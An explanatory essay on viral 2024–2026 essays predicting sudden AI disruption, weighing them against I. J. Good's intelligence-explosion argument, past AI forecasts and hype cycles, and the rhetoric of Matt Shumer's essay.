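# Viral essays about sudden AI disruption: how they spread, move markets and compare with the evidence

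## What the essays predict and the terms used to judge them

On Sunday, 22 February 2026, CitriniResearch, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028. It looks back on an economy in which AI has replaced office workers, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak. The real S&P 500 fell 1% the next day. In *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Stan Choe (2026) attributed the fall to tariffs and investors' fear of AI competition, and did not mention the memo. By Wednesday, the news agency Bloomberg had suggested in *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that the week's dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

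The memo is a disruption essay, meaning a long piece for general readers or investors whose author argues that AI will change work, markets or society abruptly and soon. Several have appeared since 2024. Commentators often treat them as versions of one prediction, though their authors expect quite different things and commit themselves to very different degrees. The main ones are:

- June 2024: *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.
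- April 2025: *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a dated story in which AI takes over its own development.
- February 2026: *Something Big Is Happening*, by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who warned office workers that AI was about to change their jobs; it reportedly drew more than 80 million views.
- February 2026: *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by CitriniResearch with the investor Alap Shah, in which AI layoffs grow into a financial crisis.
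- September 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants to slow AI's progress; *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument behind several of these essays is about sixty years old. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the core passage and fills in the reasoning:

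1. People build a machine that is better than any human at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so the machine is better at that too.
3. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, the second one is more intelligent than the first.
4. The second machine is in the same position as the first, and can design a third that is better still.

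Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process that drives it is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation ends just before that condition, which is important for judging whether to welcome the explosion.

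Chalmers also restates the argument as three premises so that critics can see exactly what they would have to deny. He distinguishes AI of at least average human intelligence, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that the first will exist before long (within centuries), the second soon after the first (within decades), and the third soon after the second. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, stops capable designers from using their abilities. Someone could accept all three and still expect nothing dramatic this century, although Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half.

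Good's steps leave open how long each redesign takes, and much of the dispute is about that. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each redesign doubles the designer's speed. The second then takes one year and the third six months. However many redesigns follow, the total never exceeds 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Chalmers traces this idea, the "speed explosion", to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and accepts that physical limits would stop it before speed became infinite. If each redesign is also twice as hard as the one before, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed. Every redesign then takes two years, and the machines improve at the pace computer chips kept up for decades. If each redesign is three times as hard as the last, progress slows down.

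The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the difficulty usually prevails. ("Singularity" is the popular name for the break in history that an intelligence explosion would cause.) Chip makers kept up their regular doubling from 1971 to 2014 only by adding people and money, while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. In medicine, a billion dollars of research bought more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also stresses how long the acceleration has to last. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence grows that much in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Fast growth in the past is weak evidence for growth like that. A well-known 1960 extrapolation had world population reaching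 infinity in 2026, but growth slowed long before then.

One reply to Thorstad is that the number of artificial researchers could grow rapidly. Chalmers notes an early version of this argument in Solomonoff's article. Once an AI can do research, its owner can run many copies, so the workforce might expand faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad's examples come from fields where the researchers were people, who couldn't be copied. The examples give a reason to doubt that an explosion would sustain itself, but they don't show whether copying researchers would be enough to keep it going.

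### Vinge's dates

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of a runaway process. He predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

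The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge was specific and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He added that if designers could not automate their increasingly complex work, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never begin. Chalmers, writing seventeen years later, distrusted this method because he thought that software was the bigger obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

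Vinge's predicted window has four years left. Besides AI, he allowed for computer networks that "wake up", people joined so closely to computers that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. Including these other routes makes his prediction more likely to come true, but less useful for understanding what the recent essayists have in mind.

### Two predictions that often travel together

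Vinge also expected automation to take over "higher and higher level jobs" as the singularity approached, until old predictions of true technological unemployment proved correct. Good had made the same connection in 1959, when he wrote that people would no longer need to work once machines took over the problems of science and technology. Recent essays still make this connection. Shumer's essay describes AI that helps build better AI and warns office workers in the same few pages. CitriniResearch's memo is about jobs and credit, but it ends by recommending two companion pieces by Shah in a series called the Intelligence Explosion.

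The essays make two separate predictions. One is that AI speeds up its own development, so each generation of systems arrives sooner than it would if people did all the research. The other is that AI abruptly displaces workers and firms.

Amodei writes that the first is already happening. Since roughly the summer of 2026, he says, AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Elsewhere in the essay, he lists economic disruption as a risk, alongside loss of control and misuse.

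CitriniResearch tells a story of the second kind. A company in its memo used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its total bill has dropped from $105 million to $90 million. The people it dismissed buy less, and the firms that used to sell to them lose revenue, cut their own staff and buy more AI. The models have to keep improving for this loop to continue, but human engineers could make all the improvements, so no AI has to design its successor.

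Either could happen without the other. AI could double the speed of AI research next year while hospitals waited for regulators and banks waited for contracts to run out. Even CitriniResearch's memo includes some of this delay. Its companies set their 2026 software budgets in late 2025, so the new coding tools don't affect what they buy until the middle of 2026. Conversely, AI research could stall tomorrow, and a recession could still push thousands of firms to replace staff at the same time with systems already on sale.

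Self-acceleration would make displacement more likely, since more capable systems can do more jobs, but somebody would still have to buy the systems and reorganise the work around them. Signs of self-acceleration would appear in how fast laboratories produce better models and how much of the research AI does, and signs of displacement in hiring, wages and company accounts. Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. He distinguishes it from a group of weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

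### Scenario, forecast and report

The essays also differ in what kind of statement their authors are making. Here is one invented claim about unemployment in three forms:

- Scenario: "It is July 2028. US unemployment reached 10% last month as firms replaced their office staff with AI."
- Forecast: "There is a 5% chance that US unemployment will reach 10% by June 2028."
- Report: "US unemployment reached 10% last month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics said on Friday."

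A report states that something has happened, so a reader can check it today. A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and readers can check and score it only once that date arrives. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster above would score 0.0025 if unemployment stayed below 10% and 0.9025 if it didn't. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. A large number of scores shows whether the events the forecaster gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time.

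A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future. Its author doesn't claim that it is likely, so it isn't refuted if it doesn't come true. Critics can judge it by how many steps it has and whether each would follow from the one before. In CitriniResearch's memo, layoffs cut spending, the slump spreads, loans to software companies default, life insurers that hold the loans come under strain, and the mortgage market starts to weaken. CitriniResearch gives no probabilities, but as an illustration, if each of five such links had an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole chain would have a chance of about one in three.

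A scenario can look just like a report. The memo's main text opens with "The unemployment rate printed 10.2% this morning" and includes invented headlines throughout, credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*. Only the preface, with the phrase "a scenario, not a prediction", and a few lines at the end show that the events are hypothetical. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news. The broadcast included occasional notices that it was a drama, but according to Krugman, thousands of Americans panicked anyway.

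Authors also switch forms partway through an essay. CitriniResearch says at the start that it isn't making a prediction, but in its closing lines it returns to February 2026 and says it is "equally certain that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate", adding that the premium on human intelligence will narrow. The disclaimer doesn't cover those sentences, but they aren't proper forecasts either, because they give no date and don't specify how far the premium has to narrow. Good's 1965 forecast was better because anyone can judge it wrong. It gave a probability above one half ("more probable than not") and a deadline of the end of the twentieth century. Vinge also gave exact years, though his word "surprised" is vaguer about the probability.

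### Hype and bubble

Critics of the essays use two words in particular. The first is hype, which is promotion or coverage that raises expectations beyond what the evidence supports. (The hype cycle is a further theory, that expectations peak, collapse and then recover.) Calling an essay hype therefore means comparing it with the evidence its author had at the time. Its tone and audience can't replace that comparison, since a hurricane warning can be alarming, widely read and correct. Shumer's essay drew eighty million views, but that doesn't show whether he was right.

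An author's interests are a good reason to look harder at a warning, but they don't settle whether it is hype either. Amodei's company sells AI, and a claim that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous can also serve as advertising. He acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype for its warnings. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what the warnings claim and what evidence there was for them.

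A bubble is a rise in asset prices well above what expected future income justifies, sustained by the expectation of further rises. An investor who wants a 5% return will pay $100 for a share that pays $5 a year. If the price climbs to $200, that is a bubble if buyers still expect $5 a year and buy because they think someone will pay $250 next spring, but not if they have good reason to expect $10 a year. Nobody can observe expected income directly, so two analysts can disagree in good faith about whether the $200 price is a bubble.

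An alarming essay may have nothing to do with a bubble, or may even push prices down, as many people believe CitriniResearch's did. In that memo, shares fall because AI works better than expected and ruins the customers of ordinary companies, while the chip maker Nvidia keeps posting record revenues. That is different from a burst AI bubble, where the usual fear is that AI will earn too little to repay what companies have spent on it. Choe found both worries on Wall Street on the same Monday, when investors were selling companies that AI might undercut and wondering whether Alphabet and Amazon would ever recoup the money they were spending on Nvidia's chips. Both worries could turn out to be justified if AI takes customers from software firms and competition keeps AI's own prices low.

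## Earlier waves of AI predictions and the hype-cycle model

Sceptics often respond to the recent essays by pointing to earlier AI predictions. They say researchers promised thinking machines in the 1950s and profitable ones in the 1980s, and that funding collapsed both times when the promises failed. Much of this is true, but some of the most quoted forecasts are doubtful, and one of the two funding collapses may not have happened.

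### The perceptron in the newspapers and in the laboratory

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research held a press event in Washington about the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing with Navy funding. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In a second article a few days later, Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He also predicted that they would instantly translate speech into another language after one more step, which he called difficult.

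Before any perceptron had been built, Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation of one on an IBM computer. It had to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and it was correct in 97 of 100 trials. But it hadn't learned what a square was. It compared patterns by how much they overlapped, so it couldn't have told squares from triangles of about the same size scattered at random.

The Navy contributed to the exaggeration, although later accounts tend to blame either the reporters or Rosenblatt. In 1958 it announced a system that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" in the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter*, which went only to government agencies, contractors and contributors. The newsletter article doesn't mention walking or consciousness. But Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and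 beyond* quotes a 1958 remark by Rosenblatt about the possibility of brains that could "reproduce themselves on an assembly line" and would be conscious of their existence, so reporters didn't invent the claim about consciousness.

The first real machine, the Mark I, had its public demonstration in June 1960, and the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1960) describes how it worked. A 20-by-20 grid of photocells registered a pattern, such as a white letter on a black background. Each lit photocell sent signals through random wiring to some of the machine's 512 "association units". A unit switched on if the total of its incoming signals exceeded a threshold, and it then sent out a signal with an adjustable strength, positive or negative. These stored strengths were the machine's whole memory. A response unit added up the signals and gave one answer if the total was positive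 and another if it was negative. A trainer intervened only when the answer was wrong, forcing the right one, which shifted the strengths of all the active units in that direction.

After forty exposures to each letter, the Mark I identified all 26 letters of one typeface without error. When the researchers added letters from other typefaces, it was right 79% of the time. In another experiment they deliberately gave it wrong corrections 30% of the time while teaching it to tell E from X, and it still learned to do so perfectly. Rosenblatt said that the Mark I could manage "only the simplest pattern recognition tasks" and was interesting for its principles, but he made extravagant claims about its successors. In a 1962 book he complained that the press had handled the first announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

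### Forecasts of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate the 1960 forecast. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service.

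That is a weak defence of the technical forecast. A person can have a comparative advantage over a machine that is better at everything. If the machine is ten times as good as a person at bookkeeping and twice as good at plumbing, and machines are scarce, it makes sense for the machine to do the books and the person to do the plumbing. In Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, the historian Thomas Haigh also quotes Simon as predicting that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". The context does change the meaning of Simon's employment forecast. He was working out which jobs people would move into, so he can't be cited as an early predictor of mass unemployment.

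In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, sixteen years away. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was twenty-four years away.

The most famous forecast of the period is probably a misquotation. Brad Darrach's *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, which would then educate itself and reach genius level within months. When Minsky saw the quotation in print, he denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour, but Bert Raphael, one of the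 project's leaders, said that the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

Minsky's memory isn't conclusive either. He later said that in 1970 he had agreed with a colleague's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. A safer example of his optimism is from 1967, when he wrote under his own name that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

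Simon, Good and Minsky weren't typical of their field. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said in twenty to fifty years, and 42% said in more than fifty, which meant after 2022. Most early AI papers gave no dates. Muehlhauser thinks doubters may have had less reason to publish their expectations, in which case the surviving forecasts make the field look more confident than it was.

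### The Lighthill report and the disputed first winter

Governments had begun to check the promises by then. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he approved of factory automation and of computers as tools in psychology and neurology, but dismissed AI research for its own sake. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities.

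Lighthill's report is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, showed that the council had steered him towards the findings it expected. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. The council did print a reply from Michie in the same volume. Lighthill could still have been right, since programs that worked on small problems were failing on larger ones. But if the council had largely made up its mind beforehand, the funding cut doesn't show how badly the research had gone.

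Popular histories call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", but Haigh doubts that there was one. He counted the members of the main American computing society's special interest group on AI and found 1,241 when the Lighthill report came out, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, however. The famous laboratories at MIT and Stanford depended on the Pentagon's research agency, which Congress had restricted to work with a military purpose, so they may well have had a hard decade while AI spread to other universities. Their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so histories of the field came to reflect their experience.

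### Expert systems

In the 1980s, investors put money into a more modest kind of AI called expert systems, each of which imitated a specialist in one narrow job. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down the answers as if-then rules and loaded them into a program that applied them to new cases. When the program got a test case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the error and asked the specialist what to change.

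The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into lists of the right parts. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States, Britain and other European countries responded with programmes of their own.

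Very little of this was about human-level AI. Muehlhauser's sources include only three forecasts of it published between 1971 and 1992, none closely connected with expert systems. People who say that AI "failed twice" are therefore combining two different promises. In the 1960s, a few researchers expected a general intelligence, which didn't arrive. In the 1980s, companies expected useful software for narrow tasks and got some, but it cost too much to keep running.

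Several researchers saw trouble coming. At a conference in 1984, when money was pouring into AI, Drew McDermott of Yale imagined the field five years later. In his scenario, the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles didn't work, every start-up failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects so that nobody would think they were doing AI. He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter scientists feared would follow an atomic war. McDermott offered the scenario as a worst case and thought it unlikely, but Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that most of it came true by the end of the decade.

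The main commercial problem with expert systems was maintenance. Companies bought them to reduce their need for scarce experts, but then had to hire specialists who were also scarce to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff for this, which few companies could afford. The Pentagon had abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. In 2010 authors mentioned artificial intelligence in books less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

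### Joy's essay in *Wired*

AI was still out of fashion when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) would be dangerous in a way nuclear weapons were not. A bomb explodes only once, and building it takes rare materials and a large organisation. Intelligent robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines might copy themselves, and a small group with the knowledge could make them.

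Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which works out at one doubling every eighteen months. He thought this might be enough to build a machine as intelligent as a person. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that scientists should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Newspapers covered the essay widely. Like Amodei a quarter of a century later, Joy was a leading figure in the industry he wanted to restrain.

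John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about technology and society, replied that Joy had projected the technology's progress without considering how people would respond to it. Public opposition was already holding back genetically modified food, for instance. Nobody has built the self-replicating machines that Joy feared, although the date he gave for the computers has not yet arrived.

Joy's essay also fits badly into a history of AI booms and busts. Many people were reading that machines might replace humanity, but investors had lost interest in AI and were instead enthusiastic about internet companies, whose shares had just peaked.

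### The hype cycle and its tests

The usual picture of such episodes is the hype cycle, a chart that the research and consulting firm Gartner has published since the 1990s. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, present it as a way to separate hype from reality and to help companies decide when to adopt a technology. The curve has five stages:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough or a demonstration attracts attention, usually before there is a product to buy.
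2. Peak of inflated expectations: publicity runs ahead of what the technology can do.
3. Trough of disillusionment: early projects disappoint, and attention falls away.
4. Slope of enlightenment: the remaining developers learn what the technology is good for, and improved versions appear.
5. Plateau of productivity: people value the technology realistically, and its use spreads.

Gartner's hype cycle plots "expectations", which has no unit, against time. Technologies can move along it at very different speeds. According to *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (Meyer, Passante and colleagues, 2023), Gartner put quantum computing near the start of the curve in 2011 and at the peak in 2021, when it expected the plateau to be at least another ten years away.

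Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place each technology on the hype cycle. Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center described the cycle as "not specifically based on data", but added that the analysts' opinions often match those of other well-placed observers. The writer David Gerard traces the curve to a magazine article by a consultant, Howard Fosdick, who admitted that he hadn't quantified his observation.

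According to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, a 1999 hype cycle chart for e-business correctly predicted both the crash of 2001 and the later recovery. But Gartner has published many charts, and some would turn out right even if the curve had no predictive value.

*The Economist* tested the hype-cycle pattern in 2024 by following technologies over time. According to a summary on Spokes.wiki, perhaps a fifth of them went through the whole sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and wide adoption. The summary also says that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out, although the curve shows recovery as the normal course. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, only about half entered the trough at all.

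The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 onwards. He found that few technologies moved identifiably along the curve and that most of the important ones hadn't appeared on the charts early in their adoption, according to PrivacyTools' *Gartner hype cycle*. In 2013, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the rise and fall of expectations took very different shapes.

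Whether AI appears to fit the hype cycle depends on what the analyst tracks. References to artificial intelligence rose in the 1980s, collapsed and then recovered in the 2010s, which looks like a hype cycle. But the recovery came from neural networks, the family of methods that includes the perceptron, and expert systems never recovered. Someone who bought shares in an expert-system company in 1988, expecting the plateau that the hype cycle predicts, would have lost the money. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, went through impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. But relational databases became standard in business, and Oracle, which sells them, is one of the world's most successful companies.

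### Why promises run ahead of results

Sociologists have a better account of why the promises keep coming. In his 1993 doctoral thesis, van Lente described how a researcher promises a capability to win attention and money. If enough people believe the promise, funders set up programmes, firms hire specialists and rivals join in so as not to fall behind. The capability then becomes a requirement, because budgets and careers depend on it. Mads Borup, van Lente and two co-authors wrote in 2006 that expectations are "performative", meaning that they help to shape the future they describe by attracting money and allies to it.

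Marshall Yovits, who managed the perceptron grant at the Office of Naval Research, later defended the publicity, saying that a government agency needs press releases to keep public support. Charles Rosen, who worked on Shakey, thought that Darrach had written a lot of rubbish in the *Life* article, but he was glad of the notoriety.

In the 1980s the obligations were more specific. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, campaigned for public money by warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. The Pentagon promised Congress direct military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. When the vehicle disappointed, officials could judge the programme against that promise. The work it funded at Carnegie Mellon University still became a foundation for later self-driving research.

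The physicist Savannah Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, sees similar pressures in AI research now. Plentiful funding with short deadlines rewards researchers who exaggerate the speed and originality of their work. She calls this the "novelty trap", a term she borrows from an earlier author. Researchers whose technology works also need money and allies, so they face the same pressures.

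### How far the precedents reach

Some of the old forecasts have had time to come true:

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Simon, 1957 | A computer beat the champion in 1997, thirty years late |
| Machines will recognise people and call out their names | Rosenblatt, 1958, no date | Common by the 2010s |
| Machines will translate speech instantly | Rosenblatt, 1958, no date | Available on phones by the 2010s |
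| Machines will be capable of any human work within twenty years | Simon, 1960 | False in 1980, and still not true of much physical work |
| An ultraintelligent machine will exist around 1994, give or take ten years | Good, 1970 | Nobody had built one by 2004 |

The forecasters were better at predicting what machines would eventually do than when they would do it. Their record on timing is only a modest reason to distrust a confident date in a new essay. The famous early forecasts came from a handful of people, several of whom knew each other and worked on the same methods, so their errors weren't independent. Muehlhauser likewise warns against drawing strong conclusions from the record, because much of the larger collection of forecasts he examined came from a few social circles.

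People who dismiss AI claims also make mistakes about timing. Thais wrote in 2024 that only a handful of self-driving prototypes had been tested on public roads, but Waymo had been carrying paying passengers in Phoenix without a driver since 2020. She called self-driving cars perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology, and the executives she quoted had promised too much. Elon Musk, for example, called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits to a larger misjudgement. About a decade ago, he thought that people he knew who staked their careers on AI were making "a pretty bad bet", but it succeeded more than he could have imagined.

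The early sceptics who look best today criticised particular methods. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI programs of the day, and Muehlhauser, who expected to find the critique poor, concluded that it was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the 1960s, so his criticism doesn't automatically apply to machines that learn from examples. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, whose components would do in groups what none could do alone, and he thought it quite possible that someone would build one. Modern neural networks work in much that way, though they run on digital chips. They became practical when graphics processors provided enough computing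 power and the internet provided enough examples, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

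## How the essays persuade

Few readers of a new disruption essay know this history, and fewer can test its technical claims, so their reaction depends heavily on how the author presents the case. Matt Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening* is a useful example because so many people outside the technology industry read it. Shumer posted the essay, which runs to nearly 5,000 words, on the social network X in February 2026. The business magazine *Fortune* then ran a shorter version, Shumer's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), which kept most of the alarming claims but left out supporting evidence in the sections on measured trends and on AI building AI.

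### The insider who can no longer keep quiet

Shumer has spent six years building an AI start-up and investing in the field. He writes that he has been giving friends and family "the polite, cocktail-party version", because the honest one makes him sound as if he has lost his mind. Nahman called this a "whistle-blower's tone" in *The "world" according to AI pushers* and described reading the essay in bed with her chest tightening. *The speed with which AI is evolving is startling* (2026), a post on the blog Bayou Renaissance Man, described Shumer as having more authority than most "so-called 'experts'".

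Unlike most whistle-blowers, Shumer reveals nothing that outsiders couldn't find out. Anyone could use the models he describes for $20 a month, and he admits that he has almost no influence over the few hundred researchers who decide what comes next. His company, OthersideAI, sells HyperWrite, a writing assistant that runs on large language models. That makes him a good witness to what the tools did for him and a weaker one to what laboratories will release next year, but it gives him no special knowledge of what hospitals or law firms will do.

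Even people who have worked inside AI laboratories have firsthand knowledge of only some of what they claim. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that Coxon could report what people at those companies were thinking, but judged some other claims speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had produced no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs.

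Shumer also has money at stake. Besides running OthersideAI, he backs the AI infrastructure companies Etched and AgentRelay, according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026). Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, points out that a sense of urgency raises the value of an AI company, though he adds that this doesn't make Shumer wrong. Shumer tells readers to buy Claude and ChatGPT, which other companies make. He also invites them to follow him on X for advice on which model is best.

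His record is a more serious problem. In September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of a model from Meta, as "the world's top open-source model". Outside testers couldn't reproduce its scores, and some accused him of fraud. VentureBeat reported at the time that Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself. About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem. According to VentureBeat (2024), he reported that a bug had inflated some results. The corrected score on one mathematics test was 70.8% instead of 79.7%, while the score on a general-knowledge test rose slightly. Some users suspected that the online version had secretly passed questions to Anthropic's Claude. Chaudhary denied this and said Shumer had no access to the servers, but admitted that they shouldn't have launched without testing.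 Many critics remained unconvinced. Shumer disclosed only later that he had invested in Glaive.

This is relevant to how far to trust Shumer's descriptions of product performance, which make up much of his essay, but not to whether AI was improving in 2026.

The letter also took more preparation than its chatty style suggests. In a *New York* magazine interview reposted by QOSHE, *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), Shumer said he first wrote it for his parents. He gave an AI a set of articles he admired, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and had it interview him. The first round of questions took more than an hour, and after further rounds he had a "huge dossier" of his beliefs. He also used the AI to refine his ideas and phrasing. In the letter's acknowledgements, he thanks three people for reading drafts but doesn't mention the AI.

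Critics called the result "AI-generated word salad". Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle's reply that if word salad could convince so many people, the critics should expect AI to be more disruptive. Her point is fair for persuasive writing, but chain letters persuade people too, and a persuasive essay about legal work is poor evidence that AI can do legal work.

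### The comparison with February 2020

Shumer opens by asking readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd, and how the world had changed three weeks later. He thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

The comparison with February 2020 reminds readers of a time when they were wrong. It also turns their doubts into support for the claim, since people at that stage would think the warning was overblown. But people think the same of warnings that really are overblown, and the comparison contains no evidence about AI. Readers remember February 2020 because the alarm was justified, while fewer remember 1976, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

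The two threats also spread differently. A virus spreads without anyone's permission, whereas AI, as Pavón writes, has to get through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. Shumer concedes some of this, but only after readers have had the three-week version in mind for several pages. He says that disruption will "take some time to ripple through the economy" and that regulated industries will adopt AI more slowly.

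In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026), Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, object mainly to Shumer's use of fear. They grant that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed. But they say that anyone who opens with a pandemic that killed millions must know it will frighten people, and that frightened voters press legislators to restrict AI. They would rather present AI as an opportunity, with examples such as a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and helped to get him life-saving care. These examples are also anecdotes, and they don't answer Shumer, because the same tool could help that father and put a paralegal out of work.

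Chilson and Frazier also see a contradiction between Shumer's claim that a few hundred people are shaping the future and his claim that anyone can now build an app by describing it. Both claims can be true, because a few companies decide what the models can do while millions of people choose how to use them.

### The coding anecdotes

The core of the essay is Shumer's account of his own work. He describes an app in plain English and leaves his computer for four hours. The AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons, and fixes the problems it finds. When he tests the result, "it's usually perfect". He says he spent that Monday this way, and tells readers that people in technology are "not making predictions" but reporting what has already happened to them.

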